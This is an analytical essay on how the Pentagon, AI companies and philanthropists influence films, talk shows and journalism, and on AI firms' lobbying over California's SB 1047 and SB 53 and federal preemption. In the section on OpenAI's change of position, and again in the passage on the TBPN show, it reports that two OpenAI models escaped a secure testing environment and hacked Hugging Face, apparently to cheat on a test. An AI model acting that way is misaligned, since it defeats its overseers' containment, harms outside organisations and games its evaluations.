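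Task & Purpose's *Pentagon reportedly upset over Netflix’s nuclear war movie ‘A House of Dynamite’* reports that the agency told its staff to be ready to "address false assumptions". The agency disputed the $50 billion price given in the film, although Bloomberg's report put the cost above that figure. It also argued that a story in which deterrence fails reinforces the case for missile defence.

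Screenwriter Noah Oppenheim responded to the Pentagon's objection on MSNBC and CNN, saying that the film was accurate and that he welcomed the conversation. He described the dispute as one between the Pentagon and "subject matter experts", according to TheWrap's *‘A House of Dynamite’ Screenwriter Says Pentagon’s Objection to Film*. The experts TheWrap names are a senator, a retired general and two journalists, none of whom is a missile engineer.

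The technical case against the memo comes from a report by the American Physical Society, a scientific association, which found that the interceptors had succeeded in 55% of the 20 tests since 1999. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, cited the report in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 30 October 2025 (Senator Markey's office, 2025). He added that the military had "scripted" the tests for success, with known targets, no realistic decoys and perfectly timed launches. He accused the department of dishonesty and asked for its full test record, the data behind the 100% figure, an account of how realistic the tests were, and its plans for future ones.

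The two percentages are compatible. A 55% success rate over 20 tests means 11 hits and nine failures, and if every recent test succeeded, all nine failures came earlier. The agency may well have improved its interceptors since then. But 20 tests in 26 years is fewer than one a year, so a perfect decade could consist of very few tests. If there were only four, a system that worked half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of passing them all. The agency's claim could therefore be true and still be weak evidence that the film was wrong.

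A rough calculation also suggests that the film's double miss is unlikely but plausible. If each interceptor has a 61% chance of hitting and the two succeed or fail independently, both will miss about 15% of the time. Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of missile defence, told Bloomberg that the attack in the film was "arguably about as easy as they come" to defend against, because a real enemy might launch several missiles, add decoys and strike the defences themselves.

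Under a production assistance agreement, officials would have reviewed the scene in the script and could have made their help depend on a different outcome or percentage. Without one, they could only brief their staff and argue in public. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that nobody had consulted it and that the film "does not reflect the views or priorities of this administration". Bigelow shot the film in late 2024, before that administration took office.

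Officials can also criticize a production publicly. In the same month, the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, accused Netflix of feeding "woke garbage" to its audience over *Boots*, a drama with gay characters in the military. Such criticism may well make other producers more cautious, but viewers can still watch the production and compare it with the official reply.

### Hegseth, Michael Bay and the Iran rescue film

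In April 2026, US forces rescued the two crew members of an F-15E fighter shot down over Iran. On 20 May, Universal Pictures announced a film about the mission, to be directed by Michael Bay and based on a forthcoming book by the journalist Mitchell Zuckoff. Bay said in a statement that he would celebrate "the true heroism and unwavering dedication of our service members" (The Washington Times, 2026).

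CNN reported on 2 December that Hegseth and a close adviser, Tami Radabaugh, had met Bay at the Pentagon to discuss a film about the rescue. According to *Hegseth’s Glamour General Plots Hollywood Close-Up* (Rosciglione, 2026), CNN had the account of the meeting from several unnamed sources. A single source told CNN that Bay had learned classified details of the mission. Citing the same CNN report, *Tami Radabaugh met Michael Bay at Pentagon on Iran War film* (Carter, 2026) says that Radabaugh visited military bases with Bay while his team interviewed people for the film, including the aircrew who flew the rescue.

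Radabaugh used to produce *Fox & Friends*, the television programme Hegseth appeared on. She told CNN that she does not have final approval over official statements or social media posts, and Pentagon officials denied that she has more influence than Hegseth's other advisers, according to Raw Story's *Shockwaves as Fox News producer caught 'running the Pentagon' with extraordinary influence* (2026). These denials concern her power within the Pentagon and do not address the meeting with Bay.

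Rosciglione writes that Radabaugh was trying to enlist Bay, and Carter writes that Radabaugh and Hegseth made the pitch. The dates make this doubtful. Simkins (2026) reported in *Michael Bay slated to direct film on rescue of F-15 crew* that Bay had already confirmed the project in May, and CNN said only that the meeting took place "in recent months". Hegseth may have joined a film that was already under way.

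None of these accounts mentions a script change, and Carter describes formal Pentagon backing as unresolved. Officials have reportedly supplied only access so far, and the people Bay interviews work for Hegseth, who met with him. Two of CNN's sources said one of the rescued airmen had asked a lawyer whether he could refuse a *60 Minutes* interview even if Hegseth ordered it. If that is right, crews who talk to Bay's team may not feel free to describe what went wrong.

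However, Bay may not need persuading. *Transforming Transformers into Militainment*, a critical study of his first two *Transformers* films, calls them Defense Department promotions in disguise. A director with that record and a defence secretary who wants a heroic film would probably agree without pressure, which would make this a selection effect. The Pentagon's choice of subject still matters, because audiences could end up seeing only the successful rescue on screen. It refused to help a documentary about a failed rescue in Iran, and its leaders have now met the director of a film about a successful one. Different officials made those decisions years apart, so they don't amount to a policy.

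### Whether reviewers mostly correct errors

Lawrence Suid, who wrote *Guts and Glory*, a history of the American military on film, saw these dealings as much more benign than Secker does. According to Suid and the Pentagon, reviewers mostly correct mistakes, producers ask for help voluntarily, and critical films still get made. In 2005, in the journal *Film and History*, Suid debated this with the journalist David Robb, who wrote *Operation Hollywood*. Alford discussed their dispute in his 2016 article.

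Secker and Alford argue in *Why are the Pentagon and the CIA in Hollywood?* that the agencies claim to care only about accuracy but also want films to portray them positively. Tricia Jenkins, in *Hollywood, Corruption and the State*, goes further and calls many aspects of the agencies' relationship with Hollywood corrupt, because it distorts the truth and narrows the range of ideas that reach the public. Roger Stahl, who made *Theaters of War*, makes a similar argument in an interview that Index on Censorship published in 2025.

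These critics are less independent of one another than they may appear. Secker and Alford write together, and Alford thanks Jenkins for consulting the archives, obtaining material from Robb and writing an early draft of his 2016 article. Their collaboration doesn't make the documents less genuine, but several books and articles that cite the same memo provide only one piece of evidence.

Suid's strongest point is that critical films get made. *Shock and Awe* and *A House of Dynamite* both reached audiences without Pentagon help. But their directors, Reiner and Bigelow, were famous, and neither film needed to borrow major military equipment such as an aircraft carrier. Counting completed films also leaves out projects that were dropped, such as the abandoned documentaries.

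His claim that producers ask for help voluntarily also holds for most of the known cases. Nolan approached the military himself and then walked away. The exception is *The Code*, where the production side was divided because the network wanted help and the showrunner refused it.

The claim about errors is partly wrong. The Ranger storyline was not an error, and embarrassing the CIA did not make the Islamabad party one. The Pentagon's written criteria also covered more than accuracy. Alford's notes include a rule against scripts that seem to approve of private citizens acting against US government policy, and a factually accurate film could break that rule.

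Suid may still be right that reviewers mostly correct details. Secker obtained two years of reports, which would cover about 200 productions at around 100 supported projects a year. These include episodes of *Cake Boss* and *The Great Food Truck Race*, and he describes political objections to only a few of the productions. Most notes on a typical script probably concern ranks, haircuts and radio calls. But deleting one war crime from a script affects an audience's view of the military more than correcting fifty medals, so a simple count of changes would support Suid even if the critics were right about the most important ones.

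Nobody can currently make even that count. For older films, Alford could cite dated letters and memos between named people, such as 1967 Defense Department memos about John Wayne's *The Green Berets* and a 1995 email from the Pentagon's Philip Strub to a *GoldenEye* producer. Alford writes in *Washington DC's role behind the scenes in Hollywood* that officials seem to have become careful this century not to write down script changes. The Marine Corps alone told him and his colleagues that its archive holds 90 boxes of relevant material.

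## What AI companies gain from warnings and reassurance about AI

Armed forces have an obvious reason to want films that flatter them. An AI company's motives are less clear when its head warns that AI might cause human extinction and the company then asks legislators to reject a bill on catastrophic risks. Critics offer two opposing explanations. One is that companies exaggerate the danger because it advertises the power of their products and invites rules that small rivals can't afford. The other is that they play the danger down to avoid regulation and lawsuits.

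### What each account predicts

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that warnings about AI are hype, because saying that a technology could destroy civilisation also implies that it is powerful and therefore valuable. They add that the executives who issue these warnings also ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight so that they can build the technology faster than China.

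Critics often add a claim about regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, held that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Suppose a law requires every AI developer to buy a safety audit costing $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $8 million would spend more than 60%. The large company might well support the law solely because it burdens smaller competitors more.

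If the capture account is right, we would expect large companies to lobby for expensive rules and resist exemptions for small firms. If the avoidance account is right, we would expect them to dispute the danger, or to accept it in general terms but object to each actual bill. We would also expect them to prefer whichever level of government is least likely to act, and to spend money on blocking laws. A company could also mix these strategies. It could use talk of extinction to impress investors and still fight every law, so opposition to a bill is evidence against capture but not against hype.

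Some executives may simply believe what they say. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that company leadership "is selected for believing in the upside" of building it. People who think nobody should build advanced AI seldom end up running the companies that do. The paper still predicts that these leaders will lobby against restraint, so being sincere doesn't determine which bills they will support. Sincerity does suggest that they would say the same things in private and would sometimes accept disadvantages that their competitors avoid.

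### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, fits well with the view that such warnings are hype, since it drew attention to the power of the companies' products without committing the companies to any action.

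However, other signatories had no such product to sell, including the academic Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Luccioni and LaCroix describe company leaders and investors as the main proponents of catastrophic-risk narratives, but they also mention open letters, some with thousands of signatures, calling for a pause or stop to AI development. A pause would have cost the companies a great deal.

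That July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to US national security within two to three years. He also argued that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). These arguments could have been self-interested, since together they make the company's product sound momentous and its work unavoidable. But someone who sincerely thought AI was dangerous, and that others would build it anyway, would have said much the same.

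### SB 1047 and SB 53

A company's response to a bill is a better test of its position on regulation than its general statements, because it has to say which obligations it would accept. SB 1047, which the California legislature considered in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols, and would have linked their liability for damage to the quality of those protocols.

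Most of the industry opposed the bill. In a letter published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade coalition objected to high compliance costs, liability and possible criminal penalties. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters but said little in them about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

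In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) praised the California bill's focus on safety but argued that only the federal government should regulate the most advanced ("frontier") models. It also supported three bills in Congress that, by its description, would back a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research resources and pay for AI education. None of these measures would oblige OpenAI to do anything. The blog post *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* complained that OpenAI hadn't named any provision of the California bill that it would oppose in federal law. OpenAI's position is close to what the avoidance account predicts, although a company can also sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state laws.

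Anthropic, by contrast, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms after amendments, one of which removed a proposed state regulator, Fortune (2024) reported. It was still concerned about overly broad enforcement and extensive reporting requirements. It also warned that serious misuse of AI could come within one to three years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. Newsom vetoed the bill.

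The companies split again over its successor, SB 53, which focuses on transparency. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation, and asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race under "state-by-state regulations impeding transistor innovation". In an accompanying letter to Newsom, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat companies that comply with federal and international safety frameworks as complying with state law. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, saying that it too preferred federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Two trade groups, CTA and the Chamber of Progress, were lobbying against the bill at the time, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

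The capture account seems to fit Anthropic best, since it is a large developer that asked for regulation, but its support for SB 53 is evidence that it wasn't trying to burden start-ups. The law requires only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic gave the exemption for smaller companies as one of its reasons for supporting it. Anthropic may still have gained an advantage over large rivals that had done less safety work, and it praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out safety measures. Its support is consistent with sincere concern, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a law that cost it a lot.

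New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and repeated that they wanted a federal law. A second, similar state law adds little to a company's costs, so the companies' support for the RAISE Act is weaker evidence of their motives than their positions on the California bills.

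### OpenAI's change of position

On 21 August 2026, two years to the day after its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to tighten their cybersecurity and to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into another organisation's computers. A month earlier, two OpenAI models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes both events. In the article's headline, Fortune added that the incidents "prove just how capable AI is at hacking", which illustrates how a safety failure can also advertise a company's models.

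Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring technology, but that the protections might also be necessary. Such rules could also bring his own company customers. His argument about small developers depends on California extending the rules to them, because the existing duties fall on companies above the $500 million threshold.

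A year earlier, OpenAI had used the same point about costs to argue for fewer state requirements. It wrote to Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". The avoidance account explains that letter, and the capture account explains the new request, but neither predicted the change. The hack is a more obvious cause. It could have persuaded OpenAI's leaders that the danger was real, that they needed to repair the company's reputation, or that competitors should have to pay for the same safeguards.

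OpenAI could have made it easier to tell which of these explanations was right by promising to monitor its models whether or not the law changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company had not said whether it would do so, and that the legislature had only days left in its session. By September, however, OpenAI said that it had expanded its monitoring during training and evaluation, and that confidence in safety must increasingly "set the pace of AI progress". It had therefore taken on at least some of the burden voluntarily. This counts against the idea that the request was only for show, but it also means that the law would have burdened OpenAI less than competitors who had not yet started.

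Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, was more critical of the industry. The Next Web quotes him as writing that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

### The campaign for federal preemption

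Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. It appeals to companies that want one set of rules for the whole country. It also appeals to companies that want almost no rules, because Congress can block state laws without putting much in their place.

Several AI companies made policy requests in March 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In the submissions, which Abiri quotes, Google asked for preemption of state laws that affect frontier models and complained that policymakers had long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". The head of Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement less than two years earlier. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and argued that state rules could undermine national security. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to "rapidly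 assess any powerful AI system", which would mean more scrutiny of its own models. It also warned that energy shortages might force American developers overseas, an implicit request for more energy of the kind that Luccioni and LaCroix expect to accompany warnings.

The campaign to preempt state AI laws has had mixed results. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, that an executive order in December created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws, and that the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the next attempt in the House, a bipartisan draft that would preempt state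 laws for three years. A safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and incident reports, and a developer's duties would depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill originally barred states from adding new obligations in the areas it covers. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, announced a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the bill. The revision would give companies a national minimum but not the single set of rules many of them want.

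The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The figure is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth based on the association's own assumptions.

Companies also seek preemption in person. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin on an industry-funded trip to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The trip is evidence that the companies had a stake and gained access, but not that they changed a bill. The House bill closest to their goal has since moved away from that goal.

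Companies' written submissions to regulators may matter less than critics assume. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI policy proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the theory that companies can capture regulators through comments alone, by overwhelming them with technical information that nobody else can match. But it counted citations and did not measure influence, and it could not cover private meetings or trips like the one to Austin.

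### The argument that safety rules would help China

Companies and politicians who oppose AI regulation often say that it would let China win a race for the most powerful AI. Suppose an American developer is four months ahead of its Chinese rivals, and a mandatory one-month safety test would cut that lead to three months. By their argument, the lost month matters more to national security than anything the test would catch.

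Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three premises behind it:

- A temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow development enough to matter in the race.
- Getting there first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

There is a reasonable case for each. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, and American export controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips, so the leader in AI might stay ahead. Audits and approvals take time and money. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that a clear imbalance of power favours peace, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to attack. If AI improves intelligence gathering, cyber operations and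 military planning, a government has good reason to fear falling behind.

Abiri's main objection to the first premise is that the American lead has shrunk quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. The MMLU figure exaggerates the change because the best models were near the maximum score and had little room to pull ahead. Even a lead of a few months could matter if a country used it to find and repair weaknesses in its networks before a rival could exploit them.

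Abiri disputes the second premise, noting that China regulates AI too. American companies are therefore not racing against unregulated competitors. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and Baidu reportedly had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed its security. Abiri also writes that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, so the delay probably varies a lot.

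Abiri's examples of regulation that speeds innovation are less persuasive. British financial firms that completed a supervised testing scheme attracted 6.6 times as much investment as firms outside it, but the scheme may have selected the more promising firms. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. This shows that a regulator with clear deadlines and enough resources can work faster, but it doesn't show that its reviews have no drawbacks. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, citing bank regulations that added more than $50 billion a year to the industry's costs.

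Abiri argues that racing makes every country less safe. A lab that rushes out a model capable of helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons gains only a brief advantage, because its adversaries soon have the same capability. In the long run, competition could push countries into deploying systems that nobody can control. This is a serious objection, but it also creates a problem for Abiri, because if capabilities spread within months, American rules alone can't keep dangerous ones from other countries for long.

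Rules can also protect a lead. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they guard their models against theft, and a developer loses its advantage over a rival that steals its model. A rule's effect on the race therefore depends on what it requires, which people who give general warnings about China seldom discuss.

### How companies and officials use the race

The argument is older than the AI boom. Abiri cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by adopting "European-style regulations". Democrats have also said that America must stay ahead, though they have argued more often that well-designed rules would help. In August 2026 leading American AI companies asked Washington for a free and competitive market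 to counter China, as Bolt (2026) reported in *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington, DC*. Political groups have also paid for videos that take a similar message to the public.

Chinese leaders also talk about a race. Xi Jinping has urged officials to master core AI technologies. In 2023, Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI but kept its controls on content. Each government can cite the other's statements as a reason not to accept limits.

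OpenAI has cited the US rivalry with China to support different positions on safety rules. In 2024 it gave competition with China as a reason to reject SB 1047. In 2026 it argued in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for a consistent testing system at state and federal level, partly because this would help build a "US-led democratic AI stack". Anthropic's 2025 submission also cited China's progress as a reason for the government to know more about powerful AI systems.

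### From civilian rules to military AI

When officials treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, a dispute about chatbot audits becomes partly about defence. The same models can summarise legal contracts and intelligence reports, so a rule that delays civilian release may also delay military use. Companies also have a commercial reason to link AI to national security, because it presents them as national assets and armed forces as natural customers. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that federal testing would help get its most capable models to the government and allies.

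In December 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned on Fox Business that America's adversaries would use AI. He appeared with the head of Anduril, which makes autonomous military systems. Two months later, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons, and two of its executives wrote that "democracies should lead" in a global competition over AI. Google could now present weapons work as a contribution to democracy, although it had once described its refusal to do such work as a matter of principle.

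The reasoning also affects arms control, because if any delay helps a rival, a treaty limiting autonomous weapons looks dangerous unless the rival is certain to obey it. Abiri argues that this fear makes the major powers wary of binding limits on AI in general. But companies in the race can still refuse some military uses. Anthropic has warned about China as insistently as its competitors, and it still had a dispute with the Pentagon.

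## Films, shows and news outlets paid for by interested parties

Some AI companies pay for films and talk shows, and philanthropists who want the public to take AI risk more seriously pay for journalism and online video. Companies' letters and testimony to legislators carry their own names, but the audience for funded media hears from a director, host or reporter and has to guess how much the funder influenced the content.

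### Who can change the content

If a script showed an AI company hiding the results of a dangerous test, a real AI company that disliked the story could respond in different ways, depending on how it had funded the production.

- If the company commissions the film, it pays before the script exists. It picks the writer and the idea, can normally ask for rewrites, and can stop paying. A story about hidden tests might never get as far as a first draft.
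- In a co-production, several companies share the costs and the decisions. Their contract settles who has final cut, the right to decide the finished version, and even a minor partner may have a veto.
- A company that pays only for marketing usually arrives when the film is nearly finished. It could ask for an edit in return, but it mostly affects how many people hear about the film.
- The owner of an outlet can appoint and dismiss staff, set the budget or close the outlet, all without commenting on a single story.
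- A donor who gives a newsroom a grant usually chooses a subject, such as AI and jobs, and the editors choose the stories. A donor who dislikes the stories can decline to renew the grant.
- In a reporting fellowship, a donor or an intermediary selects and pays a journalist who works in someone else's newsroom. The newsroom's editors assign and edit the stories, and they can refuse to publish them.

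These are only the usual arrangements. A contract can give a marketing partner a veto, or forbid an owner to interfere.

### Google's short films and 100 Zeros

In April 2025 Google announced AI on Screen, an 18-month programme to commission short films about people's relationship with AI, some of which it hoped to turn into features. Its partner is Range Media Partners, a talent firm and production company. In *A short film program to explore AI on screen*, Google asked for stories about "emotional and ethical dilemmas". The Los Angeles Times said more bluntly that the programme aimed to "portray AI in a less nightmarish light", according to Film Stories' *Google launches ‘AI on screen’ initiative*. In *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute*, Google described the films as "films about AI, not made with AI".

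The first film, *Sweetwater*, stars Michael Keaton, who also directed it from a script by his son, Sean Douglas. In the film, a man visits his childhood home and meets a holographic AI version of his dead mother. *Sweetwater* premiered at a cinema in New York, and Google planned to send it to festivals, according to Google's *AI on Screen premiere*. At the time, Google listed the second film, Sammi Cohen's *Lucid*, as coming soon. In *Lucid*, a couple desperate to escape their lives take a risk on a device for sharing dreams.

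Both premises are about private grief or escape, and neither involves job losses, surveillance or weapons, issues on which Google has critics. Neither reads like an advertisement, though, and two films are too few to show a pattern. An intimate story also suits a short film whoever pays for it.

Range represents both writers, produces the films and receives other film-makers' submissions. It is therefore in business with the films' funder, Google, and has a reason to steer its clients towards ideas that Google will like. Google hasn't announced any right to approve scripts or final cuts, but its contracts are private, so outsiders don't know whether it has one.

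Google's larger venture with Range, 100 Zeros, looks for film and television projects that Google can help fund or produce. Google sees it as a way to get creative people to adopt its newer products, including its AI tools, according to a Business Insider report summarised by Reuters. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company also wants people to think better of its technology. Newcombe criticised the venture in an article titled *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda*.

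So far the known projects don't look much like propaganda about AI. The first was *Cuckoo*, a 2024 horror film. FutureParty reported that Google helped pay for the film's marketing and that 100 Zeros got a prominent place in the opening credits. Marketing money usually comes late, so Google probably had little chance to change the story. In March 2026, 100 Zeros announced several short vertical series for phones, including a dating show, a drama set in Orange County and a dark comedy about a kidnapping.

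FutureParty reported in 2025 that Google would take on only projects meant for studios and premium streaming services. But the phone series will appear first on the Google TV app, according to Drop Media's *Google-backed 100 Zeros unveils microdrama slate led by TV talent* (2026). That makes Google both a funder and the first distributor, whereas a studio could have turned down a series that felt like a long advertisement.

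Google is most open about the outlook it wants in the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million film competition that it supports through 100 Zeros. Google invited short films and trailers that imagine "an optimistic, technology-forward future" and promised to help the winner turn a three-minute entry into a feature. Entries are due by 15 August 2026. A film about the hidden test results would hardly fit this brief, so the competition publicly selects against such films in advance, and nobody needs to cut that material from the winning entry.

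### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

TBPN is a live talk show about the technology business that runs for three hours every weekday. John Coogan and Jordi Hays started it as a weekly podcast in October 2024. OpenAI announced on 2 April 2026 that it had bought the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) reported that the two sides did not disclose the terms, but the Financial Times put the price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions* (Shontell, 2026) reported that the show had earned about $5 million in 2025 and was aiming for $30 million in 2026.

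Even at $100 million, OpenAI paid 20 times TBPN's revenue from the previous year, then decided to shut down the show's advertising business, so it evidently wanted something other than the income. Shontell suggests that TBPN could spread OpenAI's messages after more than a year of trouble with its public image, or that the company may mainly have wanted the hosts, since OpenAI's chief communications officer had left earlier in the year. Ending the advertising frees the hosts from advertisers' pressure, but it presumably leaves them dependent on OpenAI for nearly all their money.

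In a message to staff that OpenAI (2026) published, Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, said that TBPN's team would "run their programming, choose their guests, and make their own editorial decisions" and that the purchase agreement explicitly protected this independence. Sam Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). But Simo also said in her message that TBPN would report to Chris Lehane and that she wanted to use its team's marketing talent outside the show. Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, had asked California to go easier on companies that follow federal and international safety frameworks. Under this arrangement, Hays could interview a senator about an AI bill and, on the same day, promote a company that is lobbying on it.

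The Decoder argued that these promises contradict each other, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff at any time. That may be too strong, since a well-written clause could stop OpenAI from dismissing a host over a critical episode and could name somebody outside Lehane's department to settle disputes. But the clause is private, so viewers have only the buyer's and sellers' assurances that it protects anyone.

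The show still aired every weekday in November 2026 and still reported to Lehane, according to Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* found that the hosts' analysis "hews close" to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, and called this unsurprising given who owns the show. It quotes Hays's reaction after models from OpenAI, his employer, escaped and attacked Hugging Face: "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem."

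A host with no tie to OpenAI could easily have said the same, and the magazine describes similar attitudes on technology podcasts that OpenAI does not own. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, was more interested in how the hack worked than in the legal questions or the public alarm. On *All-In*, hosted by four venture capitalists, the discussion of an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a warning about extinction turned to whether he was part of a plot to shape public opinion.

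Coogan was also on good terms with Altman long before the sale. They met roughly 13 years ago, and Altman invested in Coogan's first company, according to Everything-PR. OpenAI therefore probably bought a show that already shared its views, which would explain much of the agreement between them. Ownership could still change what the hosts leave out. One remark by Hays isn't enough to show whether it has, but the broadcasts are public, so a researcher could compare how the hosts treated the troubles of OpenAI and its rivals before and after April 2026.

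The Nation (2026) estimates that the show draws around 70,000 viewers per episode. Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have all been guests, and founders and investors watch it, so it may matter to OpenAI despite its small audience.

### Founders Films

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and targeting software to armed forces. In 2025 he was raising money for Founders Films, a production company in Dallas, with Ryan Podolsky, an early Palantir employee, and Christian Garrett, an investor. *‘Founders Films’ aims to remake Hollywood with patriotism, Palantir and Ayn Rand* (Tani, 2025) described the confidential pitch deck. The company's rules were to "say yes to projects about American exceptionalism", to name America's enemies, to "back artists unconditionally" and to take risks on original stories.

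The proposed films include several about military operations:

- the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani
- Israel's 2024 attack on Hezbollah with booby-trapped pagers
- *Roaring Lion*, about Israel's 2025 attack on Iran
- *Operation: Pineapple Express*, about what the deck calls the "botched withdrawal from Afghanistan"

The deck also proposes a spy series about Chinese plans to displace the United States, a three-part version of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, and documentaries about Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey. Luckey founded Anduril, which makes autonomous military systems.

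The founders were willing to depict an American failure in the Afghanistan film, so their list is patriotic but does not always flatter the government. Sankar still has an obvious stake in what viewers think about war and military technology, and he had just joined a new Army Reserve unit of technology executives. Tani reports no investment by Palantir itself, and neither Podolsky nor a Palantir representative answered his questions.

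If the company keeps its promise to artists, it will have no editorial control once it has accepted a project, and its only influence will be in choosing projects. The promise probably has limits. According to the deck, *Roaring Lion* will show Israel defending itself against a "crazed regime", and the company might withdraw its backing if the director decided halfway through that the attack had been a mistake. The Pentagon would also have to approve the script of any of these films that borrowed military aircraft.

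All of this was still a plan in July 2025, and some people in Hollywood doubted that it would work. The media executive Barry Diller told Tani that basing productions on ideology, whether right-wing or left-wing, was unlikely to be a good business model. Tani thought the founders' films might flop, as many didactic films had before.

### Grants for journalism about AI

News organisations have less money than they used to, partly because of AI. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) points out that chatbots and search engines increasingly answer questions without sending people to news sites. A newsroom short of money will find it hard to refuse a reporter whose salary someone else pays.

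The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism says it gives its fellows training, a stipend of up to $70,000 and nine months as reporters at an outlet such as Time, Bloomberg, The Guardian or The Verge. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. If all 16 had received the maximum, their stipends would have totaled $1.12 million.

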